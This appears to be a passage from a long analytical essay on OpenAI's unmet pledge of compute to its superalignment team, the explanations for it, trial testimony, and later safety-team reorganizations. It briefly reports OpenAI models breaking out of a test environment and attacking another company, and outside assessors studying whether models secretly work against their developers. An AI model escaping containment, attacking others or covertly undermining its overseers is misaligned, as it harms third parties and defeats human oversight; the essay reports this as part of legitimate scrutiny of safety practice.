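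Murati's reported response is more damaging. According to the same investigation, when Leike complained to her about the shortfall, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been planning to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, or had been giving it to other teams, she had an obvious opportunity to say so. Her answer makes sense only if she also thought the team was not getting what OpenAI had promised. But this is a secondhand report of a private conversation, and it is unclear from the quoted passage who described it to the reporters.

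Two former employees testified about the team in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Sutskever testified that the superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on a different safety team, said the superalignment team's purpose was to keep AI in line with human values and under human control.

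Their sworn evidence helps to establish what the team was for, but the figure of 1 to 2% is not based on it. Sutskever had led the team, so he also had an interest in its reputation. Witnesses can get details wrong, and reporters can misunderstand them. For example, the Mendocino Voice (2026) reports Campbell as saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the superalignment team, but Kahn had reported about seven months earlier that it had already done so.

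### OpenAI's later version of the promise

In July 2024, two months after Kahn's article, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. They first asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). The senators had changed the promise, probably without meaning to. They made it bigger by leaving out the July 2023 baseline, and easier to keep by replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

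OpenAI accepted the broader purpose when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman went further the next day, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" and that it had said so the previous July. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduced his post.

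Altman is partly right about the announcement. OpenAI had written that many teams would contribute, so he can fairly say that the superalignment team was never meant to be the only recipient. But the 20% was for superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. On Altman's version, all of that existing work could count toward the 20%, so OpenAI could reach it by testing its next product very thoroughly, without running any experiments on how to control a superintelligence.

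Kwon's statements to members of the Senate, and Altman's, show what OpenAI was prepared to claim in public. No one can check those claims unless the company discloses how much compute each kind of safety work received.

### Which version of the promise did OpenAI break?

The reported 1 to 2% is a share of OpenAI's compute while the team existed, but the pledge was a share of its compute in July 2023, so comparing them means allowing for growth. If OpenAI's capacity was tripling every year, it averaged about 1.7 times its July 2023 level over that period, and the team would have received an average of about 1.7 to 3.3% of July 2023 compute. The table compares this with what each version of the promise required up to May 2024.

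| Version of the promise | Compute due, as a share of July 2023 compute | Did OpenAI keep it up to May 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, old and new, for the team | about 33% on average | No |
| 20% each year for the team | 20% | No |
| 5% each year for the team | 5% | Probably not |
| Most of it in the fourth year, for the team | 1 to 2% | Yes, but the team then ceased to exist |
| 20% each year for superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company | 20% | Almost certainly not |
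| 5% each year for superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company | 5% | Unclear |
| 20% each year for all safety work | 20% | Unclear |

The team didn't receive what either of the first two versions promised, even if the reported figures are inexact. If the four people quoted in The New Yorker gave a figure five times too low, the team would still have received less than a fifth of July 2023 compute. Kahn's sources independently rule out both versions. But OpenAI never wrote the first version, so only the second counts as a broken promise.

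If OpenAI owed the team 5% each year, the result is closer, and the team seems to have received between a third and two-thirds of what it was due. By May 2024 OpenAI's capacity would have been about 2.6 times its July 2023 level, so a team with 2% of it would have had slightly more than the 5 units it was due. The shortfall would be larger if capacity grew more slowly, or if the baseline included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Kahn's sources don't settle the matter, because a team could receive the full 5% and still truthfully say that it never got anything close to 20%.

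Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have told the team that most of its compute would come in the fourth year, and Murati's remark is evidence against such a plan. If OpenAI did plan this from the start, 1 to 2% was enough at first, and OpenAI broke its promise only by dissolving the team.

OpenAI has a better defense if it counts superintelligence alignment work done elsewhere in the company. For the total to reach 20% a year, other teams would have had to use between five and eleven times as much compute on the problem as the team that OpenAI called its chief bet, which is very hard to believe. A total of 5% is possible, since they would have needed only between half and twice as much as the team. If all safety work counts, 20% may have been easy or difficult to reach, depending on what OpenAI counts as safety, but that is a different promise from the one it made in 2023.

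The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the smaller total, which is a fifth of its 2023 capacity for one year. By Friar's figures, a fifth of that capacity was 0.04 GW. Even if OpenAI had provided nothing so far, it could supply the full amount by giving superintelligence alignment about 0.07 GW from December 2026 until the deadline. That is less than 4% of its 2025 capacity.

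## Which explanation best fits the unmet pledge?

The day after Kahn reported that OpenAI had not kept its pledge, the legal website Lawfare published *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, by the law professor Salib (2024). Salib argues that the "best explanation" for the end of the superalignment team is that the company no longer took its own warnings seriously, and he gives reasons for rejecting several other explanations. But he was writing two years before The New Yorker reported what Murati and Leike had said about the pledge. Their remarks suggest that the people who controlled the chips never planned to hand over 20% of them.

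### Salib's argument

Salib reasons that OpenAI created the team because it thought its own technology might destroy humanity. It closed the team ten months later, almost immediately after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So either the danger had gone away or OpenAI had stopped acting on it.

OpenAI might have learned how to make any AI safe, or discovered that its systems would never be powerful enough to threaten anyone. The safety team would then have been obsolete, and its leaders might have been protesting to stay relevant. Salib finds this implausible because Sutskever and Leike, who were among the best AI engineers in the world, could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable and had no need to exaggerate a danger.

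People inside OpenAI may have come to disagree honestly about the risk. Salib replies that ten months is too short to learn enough to justify disbanding such a team, especially if the company's chief scientist is still worried. If he is right, disbanding the team for that reason would have been irresponsible, but it could still have happened, because leaders can change their minds quickly and on poor evidence.

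Salib is left with two possibilities: OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit, or it had been "just kidding all along" about the risk. He thinks the second unlikely, because companies with dangerous products, such as cigarette makers, normally hide the danger. He concludes that OpenAI was probably starting to behave like a normal company as its user numbers and valuation rose and regulation came closer.

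This is a conclusion about priorities. If the technology is still extremely risky and OpenAI has chosen profit anyway, its leaders may still believe what they believed in 2023. "Taking a risk seriously" can mean thinking it is likely or working to reduce it, and Salib's evidence is mostly about efforts to reduce it. He also doesn't consider mismanagement, or that OpenAI may have wanted to do the same research in a different way.

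Altman's later statements make a better case for a changed belief than a budget does, because they address the danger directly. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing an unrelated goal. In June 2025 he published a much more cheerful essay, "The Gentle Singularity". According to a New Yorker passage that TheZvi quotes, he still admitted that nobody had solved alignment, but he likened the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. That October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

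The timing counts against a changed belief, however. OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for chips by early 2024, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage began when the team did. For a changed belief to explain a shortage that early, Altman would have had to stop worrying within weeks of signing the extinction statement. TheZvi has a simpler account, in which Altman emphasized the risks when that was useful to him and played them down when it wasn't. TheZvi also allows that Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for business. But if incentives explain most of the changes in what Altman said, we can't learn much about his beliefs from those changes.

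### Four clues from inside OpenAI

The most important evidence is Murati's reported remark to Leike that the commitment had *never* been realistic. If OpenAI's leaders had changed their beliefs, their priorities or their view of method, the pledge would have been realistic at first and they would have dropped it later. The remark therefore counts against those three explanations and in favor of mismanagement or an insincere pledge.

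The remark is secondhand, though, and the reporters paraphrased it, so "never" may not have been Murati's word. She may also have been trying to end an awkward conversation or making an excuse, since people who abandon a promise often say it was impossible all along.

Even if the report is accurate, Murati's meaning is unclear. OpenAI could have met the smallest version of the pledge with a few percent of its later capacity. Perhaps she thought the pledge meant 20% of the company's chips immediately, which would have been painful. Or perhaps she meant that OpenAI would never put this team ahead of its products. If so, the company's priorities explain the shortage, but they hadn't changed, since safety already ranked below products when OpenAI announced the pledge.

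If Altman realized in July 2023 that the team would never get the chips and approved the announcement anyway, the pledge was insincere. If nobody worked out the cost until Leike asked for the chips, OpenAI was mismanaged. TheZvi, who titles his section on the episode "Superalignment Was Always Fake", compares it to his own experience with someone who offered to fund a new company and later told him the original offer wasn't realistic. The comparison is good, but he doesn't say whether that person lied or just promised too much, and someone in his position often can't tell.

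Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool." This is much more direct evidence, because he led the team, helped write the announcement and spoke under his own name. But he was describing what the pledge achieved, and a sincere pledge would also have persuaded safety researchers to stay. He also now works for a competitor.

To infer from Leike's remark that the pledge was insincere, we need evidence that Altman wanted this effect. The passages in TheZvi contain some. They describe Altman telling early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers taking large pay cuts to work there. They also describe a plan to make governments compete to fund OpenAI, which executives dropped after several employees talked about quitting. A man named Hedley, who had been horrified by the plan, recalled that Altman always seemed more concerned about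 losing staff than about the risk of causing a war between great powers. In the spring of 2023, after he had stopped talking about endowing a prize, Altman argued for an in-house superalignment team. So he had a motive to make a promise that would keep safety researchers at OpenAI. That makes insincerity somewhat more likely, though he could have had this motive and still meant to keep his word.

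Sutskever's loss of influence favors a different explanation, mismanagement. After Altman's return in November 2023, Sutskever "seemed to disappear" (Fortune, 2024). If the pledge depended on his standing in the company, it could have lapsed when he lost that standing, even if nobody had decided that AI was less dangerous. His loss of influence also fits a change in the company's priorities, because the remaining executives may have cared less about the team than he did. Nobody disputes that he left the board, but the evidence that he lost touch with the team comes from Kahn's anonymous sources.

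The conflict began before the pledge. In his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever says he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board acted. By July 2023, he had been considering it for about eight months. He was promising his team compute that it could get only with the support of a chief executive he wanted to replace. That may be why the shortage began early, if Kahn's sixth source is right that it did.

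The last clue is that Altman told The New Yorker in 2026, as quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". The remark fits a changed view of method best, because a leader can fear a catastrophe and still dislike the field that studies it. But someone who thinks the field exaggerates the danger could easily say the same thing. Altman also made the remark about two years after the team closed, and he didn't say that his vibes had ever been different.

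In the same interview, Altman promised only that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI had warned of human extinction when it announced a safety team in 2023, so the reply is some evidence that the company had lost interest in the problem, at least under that name, though the representative may not have known the term.

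### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to combine clues like these. An observer gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The evidence shifts the odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other.

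The starting probabilities and the chances in the table are invented to show how the reasoning works. They are not estimates from any source.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of an unmet pledge | Probability after the unmet pledge | Chance of "never realistic" | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Changed priorities | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
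| Changed view of method | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Mismanagement | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Insincere pledge | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The unmet pledge barely changes the probabilities of the explanations because it is likely under all of them. The largest likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3. The broken pledge alone is too weak to make someone sure that OpenAI's leaders stopped fearing AI unless they were nearly sure already.

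Murati's remark has a much larger effect, because in this example it is five times as likely under mismanagement or insincerity as under any change of mind. It lowers the combined probability of changed belief, changed priorities and changed view of method from 59% to 22%. The remark doesn't separate mismanagement from insincerity, because it is equally likely under both. The small gap between their probabilities comes from the unmet pledge.

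Other assumptions give quite different answers. Each row of the next table changes only one assumption, and the middle column combines the three explanations that involve a change of mind.

| Altered assumption | Changed belief, priorities or method | Mismanagement | Insincere pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| After a real change of mind, Murati would have a 30% chance of using this excuse | 46% | 23% | 30% |
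| There is an even chance that the reporters' source got her remark wrong | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Leaders who made an insincere pledge would rarely admit it (0.2 instead of 0.5) | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Insincerity starts at 10% and each of the others at 22.5% | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| Leike's "retention tool" remark also counts, and is twice as likely if the pledge was insincere | 16% | 24% | 61% |

In the row about a mistaken source, a wrong report has a 30% chance of appearing whichever explanation is true, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 5 to 2.

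Mismanagement and insincerity swap ranks several times in this table, so anyone confident in either explanation is relying mainly on assumptions about how often executives lie and how freely they admit it. The case against a change of mind is only slightly stronger. If Murati had more than about a 35% chance of saying "never realistic" after a real change of mind, then changed belief, priorities and method would together be more likely than not. Changed belief alone would be as likely as insincerity if that chance were about 56%. At that level, she would be more likely to call the pledge unrealistic if it had once been genuine than if it had been a sham, which is hard to accept.

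The calculation treats the five explanations as mutually exclusive, but several could be true at once. It also counts Murati's and Leike's remarks as independent evidence, although both come from the same investigation. TheZvi considers that investigation mostly fair but written to make Altman look suspicious. Reporters looking for evidence of deception would be more likely to print both remarks, so together they should count for less than the table implies.

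The 8% is the chance, on invented numbers, that the team did not get its compute because OpenAI's leaders changed their beliefs about AI risk. It is not the chance that they stopped fearing AI, which could have happened even if something else explains the unmet pledge. If the pledge was insincere, for example, Altman may have thought catastrophe likely or unlikely when he approved it, and his beliefs may have changed since.

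### Testimony under oath

In Elon Musk's lawsuit, lawyers questioned OpenAI's leaders under oath, mainly about money, control and honesty. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", AP reported.

Murati testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When asked, she said he had not been telling the truth. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, but called her criticism of him "completely management related" (techyes.pages.dev, 2026). Murati helped decide how much compute the safety team got, and she complained under oath that Altman managed badly and misled her, but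 did not accuse him of losing his fear of AI. Harrison Dupré's article doesn't mention the 20% pledge, so it neither confirms nor undermines the remark to Leike.

Sutskever's evidence resembles hers. Before the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever had sent its independent members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie was in one episode, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another episode, Dario Amodei had demanded control of all research at OpenAI, and Altman neither accepted nor refused.

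These episodes suggest an executive who dislikes saying no. A former board member told The New Yorker that Altman badly wants people to like him and hardly cares what happens when he deceives them. According to Amodei's notes, Altman agreed during negotiations with Microsoft in 2019 to protect the clause in OpenAI's charter that would require it to stop competing with a rival close to building safe AGI, and to help that rival instead. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block a merger with any such rival. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, according to the notes. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

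If that description of Altman is fair, he may have approved the compute pledge because Sutskever and Leike wanted it, without planning either to keep it or to break it. The unmet pledge would then be partly mismanagement and partly insincerity, and the question of which it was might have no good answer. Altman's critics, several of whom have been his rivals, may be describing him unfairly.

The witnesses are also less independent than they look. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had believed what she told him and not checked it with the other people involved. He said he learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the experience. Murati's reported remark about the pledge reached the public secondhand, so the same caution applies to it.

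Sutskever's testimony is also a problem for Salib's argument that someone who feared AI would leave OpenAI only if it had clearly abandoned safety work. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. In May 2024, he had written that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). He did have reasons to be tactful, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he was deposed and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

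Rosie Campbell's testimony is the best sworn evidence for changed priorities. She said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. She described what she saw herself, but she worked on a different team and could observe only what the leaders did.

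OpenAI's lawyers responded to Campbell by asking about compute. She agreed that commercial AI products need enormous amounts of it, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI argued throughout the trial that its mission did need that much compute, and that only a business could raise enough money to pay for it. A leader who accepts this argument can use chips for paying customers and think he is serving the mission. His priorities would look commercial to Campbell even if they had never changed.

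Altman testified on 12 May that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. He would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Its report of his testimony includes no question about the superalignment pledge. He was explaining his dismissal, but he attributed it to mismanagement rather than deception.

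One exhibit shows that even Altman's co-founders found his motives hard to read. During negotiations in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

Musk's motives were questioned too. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt did not dispute that AGI is dangerous. Without the jury present, the judge remarked to the lawyers that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. Both sides were therefore asking the jury to judge a man's stated fears by his conduct.

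### What the jury decided

The jury did not have to settle any of this, because its nine members found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).

The verdict was a clear legal victory for OpenAI, but it does not mean that the jury believed Altman or thought the company had kept its safety promises. The jury could have accepted all of Musk's claims about a betrayed charity without deciding whether Altman was afraid of AI.

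## Does closing a safety team mean caring less about safety?

When OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024, it said the research would continue inside its wider research organization. Salib thought the closure showed that the company cared less about safety. OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then, more than once giving a similar explanation. We can judge whether it was moving the work or cutting it only by looking at what happened to the people and resources afterwards.

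### What happened in May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure, and Leike soon followed. On Friday 17 May Leike criticized the company on X, and news broke that OpenAI had dissolved their team. OpenAI said it had started integrating the team's work with its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is true, the resignations did not cause the closure, and the plan to close the team may have helped drive its leaders out. But if the decision was hurried, OpenAI had an interest in making it look planned.

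The remaining researchers joined other research groups. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment and that OpenAI still had safety staff on other teams. Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) reports that Schulman also took charge of research on the risks of more powerful models.

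Schulman's appointment is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. One theory at the time was that OpenAI had expected AGI too soon and so needed less research on its dangers. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman had recently said on a podcast that AGI might be two or three years away. OpenAI would have been less likely to choose him if it had come to think AGI was far off. Still, a person can expect AGI soon without expecting it to be dangerous, and Altman may not have shared Schulman's view.

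Altman first responded publicly that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer reply, signed "Sam and Greg", that said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They favored testing current models over theoretical work on future ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* calls the statement lengthy but vague.

That preference sounds like a changed view of research methods, but it doesn't explain why the team had to be closed. The superalignment team also ran experiments on existing models, including those in its December 2023 paper. A company tests its next product to find out whether it is fit to release, and researchers may learn nothing from such a test about systems that don't exist yet.

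### Should safety researchers have their own team?

Two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes argued in The Information that the reorganization might be a good idea. Several AI safety experts had told him that separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. There are signs that this happened. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

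A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can see early versions and raise problems while they are still easy to fix, rather than first seeing the finished model days before launch, when they can do little except object. Chen gave this reason for OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research. Google and Meta have also dispersed safety teams and said that safety work should not be isolated from other work.

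The superalignment team's experience partly supports Holmes. The team had a separate identity, two famous leaders and a public promise of compute, but OpenAI still refused its requests for chips. A group helping to build the next model might have had more bargaining power.

According to Axios, critics of integration say a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. Even when a separate team fails to get resources, it has a leader who notices and can complain. The public learned about the compute shortage from people who had worked on or near such a team. Once a company spreads its safety researchers across other groups, each manager can assign one to help with a launch, and the research shrinks without anyone deciding to cut it. If 25 safety researchers each end up spending half their time testing products, the company still employs all 25, but its long-term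 research has lost the equivalent of 12 or 13.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency until the autumn of 2026, similarly said that he and his colleagues were so busy with current systems that they had little time for deeper changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*.

Holmes had doubts as well, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had also just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, and Altman was one of the four directors on it. OpenAI dealt with part of this objection in September 2024, when it announced that Altman was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

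Integration makes more sense for some kinds of safety work than for others. In late 2023 OpenAI had a Safety Systems team to prevent misuse of its existing products, while superalignment worked on future models, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. People who check the next product benefit greatly from working near those who build it. Research on controlling a superintelligence has no launch date, and no product manager is waiting for the results, so a busy group tends to put it off. The argument for integration is weakest for this kind of research, which is what the superalignment team did.

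### Did the integrated team last?

Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, about three months after taking over. Fortune (2024) names at least seven other researchers who had left by then. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Meyer.

The researchers' departures are better evidence of a decline in OpenAI's safety effort than the closure of the superalignment team was. If OpenAI meant to carry on the team's research elsewhere, it needed the researchers, and the new arrangement didn't keep them. But the departures don't prove that OpenAI wanted a smaller safety effort, since it did not dismiss the researchers and could have replaced them.

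### The later reorganizations

OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team had worked on policies to prepare OpenAI and society for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was moving his staff to other teams. The company's new chief economist took over the economic researchers. In the statement Meyer quotes, OpenAI praised Brundage's plans for independent research but gave no reason for closing the team.

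Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". If he was right about the leaders, they closed a team that prepared for AGI while agreeing that OpenAI wasn't ready for it. A change of priorities or a low opinion of the team would explain that better than a change in their beliefs about risk. OpenAI also offered to support his outside work with funding, compute credits and early access to models, so it may have thought the work was useful but not wanted to run it.

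OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 was less alarming than the team's name suggests. OpenAI had created the seven-person team in 2024 to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, describes the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. OpenAI transferred all seven people and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. We can infer almost nothing about research on catastrophic risk from this closure, though Achiam had left the company by August.

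The changes to preparedness, OpenAI's assessment of catastrophic risks from its own models, matter more. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of the preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Candela was excited about the new work, that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, governed it.

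Then OpenAI partly reversed course. In February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead preparedness. In July it merged safety with research under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of both. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put its safety organization under a research leader.

A month later, OpenAI was reported to have disbanded its preparedness team. The company says the team still exists, but most of the facts are not in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these staff all report to Jain. Scandinaro remains at the company and now works on the risks of AI that improves itself (Adnkronos, *OpenAI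 scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*).

Constantin objects that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. For instance, a model's skills in biology and hacking might be dangerous in combination, even though neither specialist group finds the model alarming. Jain could catch this by combining the groups' findings, but only if she has the time and authority.

OpenAI's reversals look more like indecision about how to organize preparedness work, or poor management, than a steady loss of interest. The company had already spread that work across teams in 2025 and then hired a new leader for it, which it would have had little reason to do if it had steadily lost interest. Still, the timing of the closure looks bad, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company only weeks earlier. The reported streamlining before a stock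 market listing also points to changed priorities.

Adnkronos lists the closures together and doubts that they are a coincidence. But the four teams had different jobs, and one mainly handled communications. OpenAI also closes teams that have nothing to do with safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the staff into research and product groups. The company said robotics was still part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed up progress. Altman was also telling employees to abandon "side quests" while the company reallocated compute.

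This habit makes any one closure weaker evidence that leaders care less about safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a company like OpenAI has a 60% chance of merging a given safety team within two years if its leaders care as much as ever, and a 90% chance if they care less. A merger is then only 1.5 times as likely under leaders who care less, so seeing one should raise an observer's confidence that they care less from 50% to 60%.

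### The missing word in the tax filing

Critics also point to a change in the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return, which no longer includes the word "safely". American nonprofits must briefly describe their "mission or most significant activities" each year, and the tax authority can use the answer to judge whether an organization is sticking to its purpose (Willison, 2026). According to Ebrahim's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, OpenAI used to write that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI wrote, "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

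OpenAI removed the word "safely." Fortune (2026) connects the removal with the company's conversion into a for-profit and reports concern that safety will now matter less. The same edit removed the clause about financial return, which would have been awkward for a company with shareholders, so it is reasonable to see the edit as a sign of commercial priorities.

However, the change in wording is weak evidence about safety itself. The old line was a short statement of purpose, so OpenAI did not delete a list of safety activities. Platformer uses nearly the same words as the new line to describe the mission that Achiam's team had to promote from September 2024, so the wording was not invented for the tax return. Whoever filled in the form may have copied the company's usual slogan.

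### Safety work that continued or grew

OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tracks catastrophic risks and who decides what to do about them, in April 2025. The new version explained the roles of the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group in more detail but didn't name the group's members. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at risky tasks, such as bioengineering.

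The largest recent addition is outside scrutiny. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to place assessors inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They can study selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI will provide compute for their tests. Apollo will publish two reports. TheZvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavorable.

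The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

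By October, OpenAI had dismissed three people whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organization, according to Kommersant. The accusation may be justified, but the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders.

Outside assessors can tell the public whether OpenAI's present safeguards work, but they don't replace the superalignment team, because somebody still has to invent better safeguards. In September 2026 an OpenAI representative blamed that year's incidents partly on models developing faster than expected and partly on a lack of measures for detecting misalignment. More long-term research might have produced some of those measures, though nobody can know what the old team would have found.

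### Four ways to tell a reorganization from a cut

If a company has only moved its safety work, that work should still have roughly the same resources and influence a year later. The way to check is to compare its compute, headcount, access to unreleased models and power to delay a launch before and after the move. Outsiders have some information about each of these at OpenAI, but rarely enough to make the comparison.

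| Measure | Sign of a real reorganization | Public data for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Long-term safety research keeps at least as many chips as before | Anonymous estimate for the superalignment team; no published breakdown since |
| Headcount | The same number of full-time researchers, with leavers replaced | Partial, mostly from reports of departures |
| Access to unreleased models | Safety staff get models earlier than before | Good for Apollo's assessment; scattered reports for OpenAI's own staff |
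| Power to delay a launch | Safety staff can stop a release that other executives want | Written procedures and some delays; no record of overruled advice |

Compute is the most useful measure for long-term research, but it has the worst data. The old team reportedly had 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, and the company could easily disclose how much the successor teams get. The figure would have to separate research on future systems from tests of current products. Otherwise OpenAI could end the research, run more product tests and report an increase.

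Headcount is easier for outsiders to estimate because researchers put their names on papers and announce new jobs. The 2024 losses are well documented, but I would also need figures for hiring and for how people spend their time.

 

Integration should give safety staff earlier access to models, so the date they first receive one is a fair test of Chen's argument. The known examples are discouraging, but they predate his merger. Staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to Meyer's sources, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed this and told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Comparable dates for models released after July 2026 would show whether the merger helped.

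OpenAI says it can stop training or delay a launch when it needs to slow down. The pauses of 2026 show that it can, but not who decides. If Altman alone decides, safety staff have influence only while he agrees with them. The most informative record would list each time the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and what the company's leaders did next.

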